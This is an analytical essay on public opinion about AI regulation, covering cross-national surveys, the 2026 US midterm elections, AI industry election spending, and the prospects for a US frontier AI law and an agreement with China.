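The best test of what people want from AI regulation is an experiment by Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, political scientists at Swedish universities, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. The survey company Dynata recruited the respondents online, with quotas for age, gender and education.

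It was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, a short text described both the benefits and the risks of using AI in that area. The proposals differed in up to three ways:

- The aim was to strengthen either people's safety against harm from AI or technological innovation in AI.
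- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

Respondents picked which of two proposals they preferred and rated each from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Because the proposals' features varied at random, the researchers could work out how much each feature affected people's choices.

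Asking people to choose between two proposals has some advantages over asking whether they agree with a statement. The results aren't skewed by people who tend to agree with any statement. The method may also make it easier for people in China to answer honestly. A single choice reveals little about someone's view of the government, because a person who picks a proposal in which technology firms write the rules might simply like the proposal's aim.

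A proposal's aim had the largest effect on people's choices. Across all seven countries, people chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, about four times the effect of who made the rules or the level at which they applied.

The 12 points understate how often people preferred safety when the two aims competed directly. The survey software never showed two identical proposals, but in three out of seven pairs, on average, both had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. Dividing 12 by the four-sevenths of pairs with different aims gives a gap of 21 points. When one proposal aimed at safety and the other at innovation, then, people chose safety about 60% of the time.

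| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation | Preference for safety over innovation | Preferred rule-maker | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Among the highest | Among the strongest | Government | International |
| United States | Among the highest | Among the strongest | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | Somewhat lower | Among the strongest | Government | International |
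| Brazil | Somewhat lower | Somewhat weaker | Technology firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Among the lowest | Somewhat weaker | No clear preference | International |
| India | Among the lowest | Modest | No clear preference | International |
| China | Among the highest | Not statistically significant | Government | National |

China's results seem contradictory because Chinese respondents were among the most supportive of regulation but showed the weakest preference for safety. The p-value for that preference was 0.072, which means that if they had no preference, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time. Researchers usually require less than 5%. Chinese respondents may still prefer safety, but the preference must be small, probably no more than about three percentage points, because about 2,000 people made nine choices each and a larger preference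 would have been statistically significant.

The most likely explanation is that regulation doesn't have to slow AI down. The Chinese state directs AI development as well as policing it, so a person who wants the government to guide the industry towards faster progress can also agree that AI "requires regulation". China's high score on that question is therefore weak evidence that its people would accept slower progress in exchange for safety. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India put more weight on growth because both countries have large AI industries and are at an earlier stage of economic development.

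Differences between individuals give the original argument some support. People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity preferred safety more strongly, as did those who found its consequences unpredictable or expected it to affect them personally. If belief in lasting control makes AI seem less risky, it probably weakens the preference for safety. But this evidence is indirect, because neither the risk scale nor the predictability scale mentions control.

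If people want AI rules because they trust the state to make them work, those with more trust in government should support regulation more. Lundgren and Tallberg found no such relationship in their experiment after accounting for country, perceived risk, knowledge of AI and other characteristics. Trust could both raise and lower support, however. A person who trusts the government may think that new rules would succeed, or that the government is already managing AI well enough without them.

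India also doesn't fit the idea that confidence and support for rules go together. In Pew's survey, Indians had little concern about AI and great trust in their country to regulate it, yet in December 2025 they were among the least likely to agree that AI requires regulation. Confident publics seem to be among both the strongest and the weakest supporters of regulation, so a government can't infer much from general confidence about AI about whether people would welcome new rules.

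Highly educated, high-income respondents in managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly and government rules more strongly than others did, though they shared the general pattern of preferences. Politicians and their advisers mostly come from this group, so they may underestimate how much other people want safety.

### Rules that slow AI down

None of the proposals in the seven-country experiment came with a stated drawback, but a YouGov survey mentioned one for regulation. English, Posthofen and colleagues analysed answers from almost 25,000 people in 12 Western countries, most of whom took part in September or December 2025. One question asked people to choose between effective government regulation, "even if this slows down the development of AI", and letting developers work freely under fewer rules.

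A majority chose regulation in every country where YouGov asked the question. The table shows the countries with the most extreme results and a few others. The second column is the share who thought AI had a positive effect on society minus the share who thought it had a negative effect. The last column leaves out people who chose neither answer about regulation.

| Country | Net view of AI's effect on society | Regulation first | Free development first | Regulation, among those who chose |
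|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | −23 | 78% | 8% | 91% |
| Australia | −10 | 76% | 10% | 88% |
| Spain | +20 | 73% | 16% | 82% |
| United States | −23 | 71% | 14% | 84% |
| Germany | −5 | 59% | 19% | 76% |
| Romania | +17 | 55% | 20% | 73% |

Optimism about AI is a poor predictor of whether people will accept slower development. Spaniards had the most favourable view of AI's effect on society, and they were slightly more likely than Americans to put regulation first. Romanians were nearly as favourable but much less likely to put regulation first, though part of that gap comes from the 25% who chose neither answer, compared with 11% in Spain.

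These majorities are far larger than the 60% who chose safety in the conjoint experiment. The wording is probably one reason, because few people oppose "effective" regulation. The alternatives also differed. YouGov offered regulation or more freedom for developers, while both proposals in the experiment were forms of regulation and one promised innovation. People seem to agree more on whether governments should regulate AI than on what the regulation is for.

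Slower development is also easy to accept when nobody says who would be worse off. It might mean waiting longer for a better chatbot or getting a new cancer drug three years late. In polls on climate policy, support commonly falls once respondents are told what their own household would pay, and support for AI rules may fall in the same way. English and colleagues found that people in most of these countries expected AI to benefit the economy at least as much as to harm it, which means many respondents have something to lose. But no large international survey appears to have asked people whether they would accept a specific sacrifice for AI safety.

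YouGov surveyed only Western countries, so its results do not cover China, where belief in lasting control may be strongest. The same question would be useful in China because respondents would have to choose between slower development and less regulation, and could not interpret regulation as help for the industry.

### Pauses and bans

Proposals to stop AI development usually get less support than proposals to regulate it, but in the United States they can still get a majority. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. That is lower than the 71% who put regulation first in YouGov's survey. The two questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but Chinese students also supported regulation more than stopping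 development.

People can also oppose companies building superintelligence without supporting a ban. They might want governments to build it instead, or dislike the idea but think a ban would be impossible to enforce. Others might be certain that humans would control superintelligence but oppose it because they don't want a few companies to have that much power.

Belief that AI will stay under human control should matter more for pauses and bans than for ordinary rules, partly because support for pauses and bans is closer to 50%. In a hypothetical country, 80% of people who doubt that control will last support safety rules, as do 60% of people who believe it will. For a pause, the figures are 70% and 30%. The table shows how support changes if the number of believers rises.

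| Share who believe in lasting control | Support for safety rules | Support for a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 72% | 54% |
| 70% | 66% | 42% |

A large rise in public confidence that AI will stay under human control reduces support for the safety rules by six points, but a comfortable majority still supports them. It reduces support for the pause by twice as much, leaving it without a majority. A government that wanted to keep a pause politically possible would therefore have to take public confidence into account more than one planning compulsory safety tests would.

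A review by the American think tank Brookings, which draws on a collection of 218 studies from 2014 to 2023, found broad support for regulating AI but little trust in either companies or governments to do it well on their own. People who doubt that officials can supervise a complicated technology may prefer a ban, because violations are easier to spot. Nobody seems to have tested this idea, but it could help explain why many Americans would rather companies didn't build superintelligence at all, while Chinese respondents who trust the state are content with rules.

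### Whether voters care enough

A majority in a poll puts little pressure on politicians if few people base their vote on the issue. The pressure depends on salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. If AI is the deciding issue for 1% of voters, a candidate who ignores them loses at most 1% of the vote. If they all switch to the opponent, the margin changes by two percentage points, which is enough to decide a close race but not most others.

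Polls on the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 differed widely on how much AI mattered to voters. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that only 1% of respondents named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest of all the options (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor (Gage 2026, *The AI factions*).

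Both figures could be accurate. A voter can call AI a major factor along with inflation, health care and immigration, but only one issue can be the main reason for their vote. NBC's question also included data centres, which affect electricity bills and local landscapes. A Pew poll from before the election gives a result between the two. AI came 11th of 16 issues in importance to voters in that poll, with the economy first, according to China's state news agency, Xinhua (2026).

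*The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. It does not list loss of control of AI among their campaign issues. This agrees with the Foundation for American Innovation's finding that voters leaned towards seeing economic disruption as the greater worry.

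A vaguer feeling of losing control may have played a part. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said at the event Mills reported on that voters were angry because the world seemed to be moving faster and was less and less in their control, not because of any one thing AI had done. This is closer to Jungherr and colleagues' statement about control over our own lives than to a fear that nobody could switch an AI system off.

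The clearest votes on AI were about data centres. The side that wanted to limit them won 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) cites a warning from Goldman Sachs that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data centre capacity. If that happened, voters worried about water and electricity might slow the most advanced AI more than any safety law has, even if they had no particular view on whether humans can control it. Some of the construction would presumably move to other states or countries.

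Democrats, who had repeatedly named AI as a priority, won large majorities in both houses of Congress. Hashim, who edits the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that AI decided few votes but that the election result may determine AI policy. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) add that AI was probably connected to issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and the sense that government serves the wealthy. They also expect the new majority to split over AI policy, because very different kinds of Democrats won seats.

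*Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) goes further and interprets the election result as support for limits on AI. Lori Trahan is a Democratic member of Congress who has already co-written a bill on the subject, so she has an interest in that interpretation. The ballot measures are evidence that voters want limits on data centres. For safety rules, polls are still better evidence than the election result, because voters who were mainly angry about prices would have helped elect the same Democrats.

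### Money, leaders and industry

Organised groups can spend money to make up for an issue's low priority among voters, and the AI industry tried to. Gage counts $72.3 million spent by AI-focused super PACs, American groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Groups that favour fast development spent about $27.9 million, and groups that want more safety or are hostile to the big technology companies spent $44.4 million. Xinhua cited a figure from *The Washington Post* of more than $185 million from the AI giants, which may include money raised but not yet spent.

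Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported that well-funded groups in favour of AI struggled to turn spending into victories. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, lost the only competitive race it entered, according to Hashim. Two groups hostile to big technology companies tried to defeat 11 candidates, and all 11 lost. But it was an exceptionally good year for Democrats, so any Republicans among the 11 might have lost anyway.

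Hashim expects these results to make members of Congress less afraid of the industry. That seems reasonable, because politicians who have seen a rich opponent's spending fail will take the next threat less seriously. The election would then have changed policy through what politicians believe about voters, regardless of what the voters intended.

Before the election, federal AI policy had been moving away from what most Americans told pollsters they wanted. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to the Washington consultancy ML Strategies (2026), President Trump nevertheless issued an executive order that December to override state rules in favour of a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Ortutay and Sanders reported that by September 2026, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but disapproval does a president limited harm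 when few voters treat the issue as a priority.

European leaders have also departed from public opinion. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, they called for less regulation and more investment to avoid falling behind other countries. Later that year, YouGov found that between 55% and 73% of people in seven European Union countries put effective regulation first. *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025), from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, reports a six-country survey in which citizens were far less enthusiastic about deregulation than their governments.

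These cases count against the idea that public confidence holds governments back from regulating AI. In Britain, Germany and the United States, most people already say they would accept regulation that slows AI down. If their governments don't pass it, the more likely reasons are competition with other countries, lobbying, and how few voters would punish them for it.

China's leaders depend even less on public demand. They can introduce safety rules that nobody has asked for, as they did in 2023 when they required security assessments for chatbots that could influence public opinion. As Wang describes, China has no independent campaign groups, so little organised pressure could force the government to adopt such rules or stop it from doing so.

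Chinese public opinion seems to matter mainly when people are unhappy and the government fears their discontent could spread. Anger over driverless taxis in Wuhan, for example, apparently made officials more worried about jobs. A confident public gives Beijing no reason to hurry with safety rules, though it would probably not object to them either. It might object to a rule that visibly eliminated jobs or slowed growth, because the leadership's popularity rests partly on rising incomes.

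### Safety laws, superintelligence and agreements with China

Public belief is unlikely to be the main obstacle to a US law on frontier AI (the most advanced models). Hashim predicts that early in 2027 Congress will pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte. He expects the new bill to include tough safety standards and compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models.

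Passing a bill would be difficult because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. WilmerHale counts 55 Democrats in the Senate and 256 in the House, so five Republican senators would have to join them. If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him, including 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican members of the House. Hashim thinks Trump might sign because the election went so badly for Republicans and the companies are likely to soften their opposition.

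Public opinion could still affect what the law contains. Voters who worry about jobs and children may be satisfied with rules on those subjects, and a politician with limited time might stop there. Tests for dangerous behaviour in frontier models would then depend on experts and campaign groups, because the public would agree in principle but give the issue little attention. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask how companies test their models before release, which suggests that legislators won't ignore the subject.

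A ban on superintelligence is harder to pass, and belief in lasting human control could make a real difference to its chances. Most Americans oppose building superintelligence, but the majority is small enough for a well-funded campaign to threaten. Opponents of a ban could argue that humans can control AI and that China would build superintelligence first, and they would hardly need to persuade people that AI is harmless. Supporters could partly counter this by appealing to people who expect AI to obey its owners but don't trust those owners.

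Any ban would also work poorly if other countries ignored it, which raises the question of an agreement with China. Neither the Chinese nor the American public is pressing for international rules. In the seven-country experiment, Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference, while people in the other five countries preferred international regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this pattern with trade and environmental policy, where opinion also tends to follow a country's competitive position.

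That result doesn't show opposition to an agreement between the two governments, because the experiment didn't ask about one. Respondents may have taken "international level" to mean a distant organisation or rules written mostly by foreigners. Most of the Chinese students surveyed in 2024 doubted that AI would be developed safely unless the two countries cooperated. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of Americans thought it highly important for their government to promote competition with China in AI, compared with 8 in 10 for keeping AI under human control. A president who gave up some of the American lead in return for safer development would probably not start with public opinion against them, though opponents would work hard to change that.

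Governments can also reach limited agreements without much public interest. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Public opinion seems to have played little part. The statement did not prevent either government from doing anything it wanted to do, whereas limits on training advanced models would restrict both much more.

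A formal treaty would need the votes of 67 American senators, so public support would matter more for it than for a joint statement. A president could avoid the Senate with an executive agreement, but the next president could drop it just as easily. Xi does not need a vote like the Senate's. Differences in freedom of speech would matter more after signing, because American reporters, courts and campaign groups might expose a company or agency that broke the agreement, while people in China who tried to do the same would risk being silenced. Each government would therefore need its own way to check on the other, such as inspecting data centres, however much the two publics trusted AI to stay under control.
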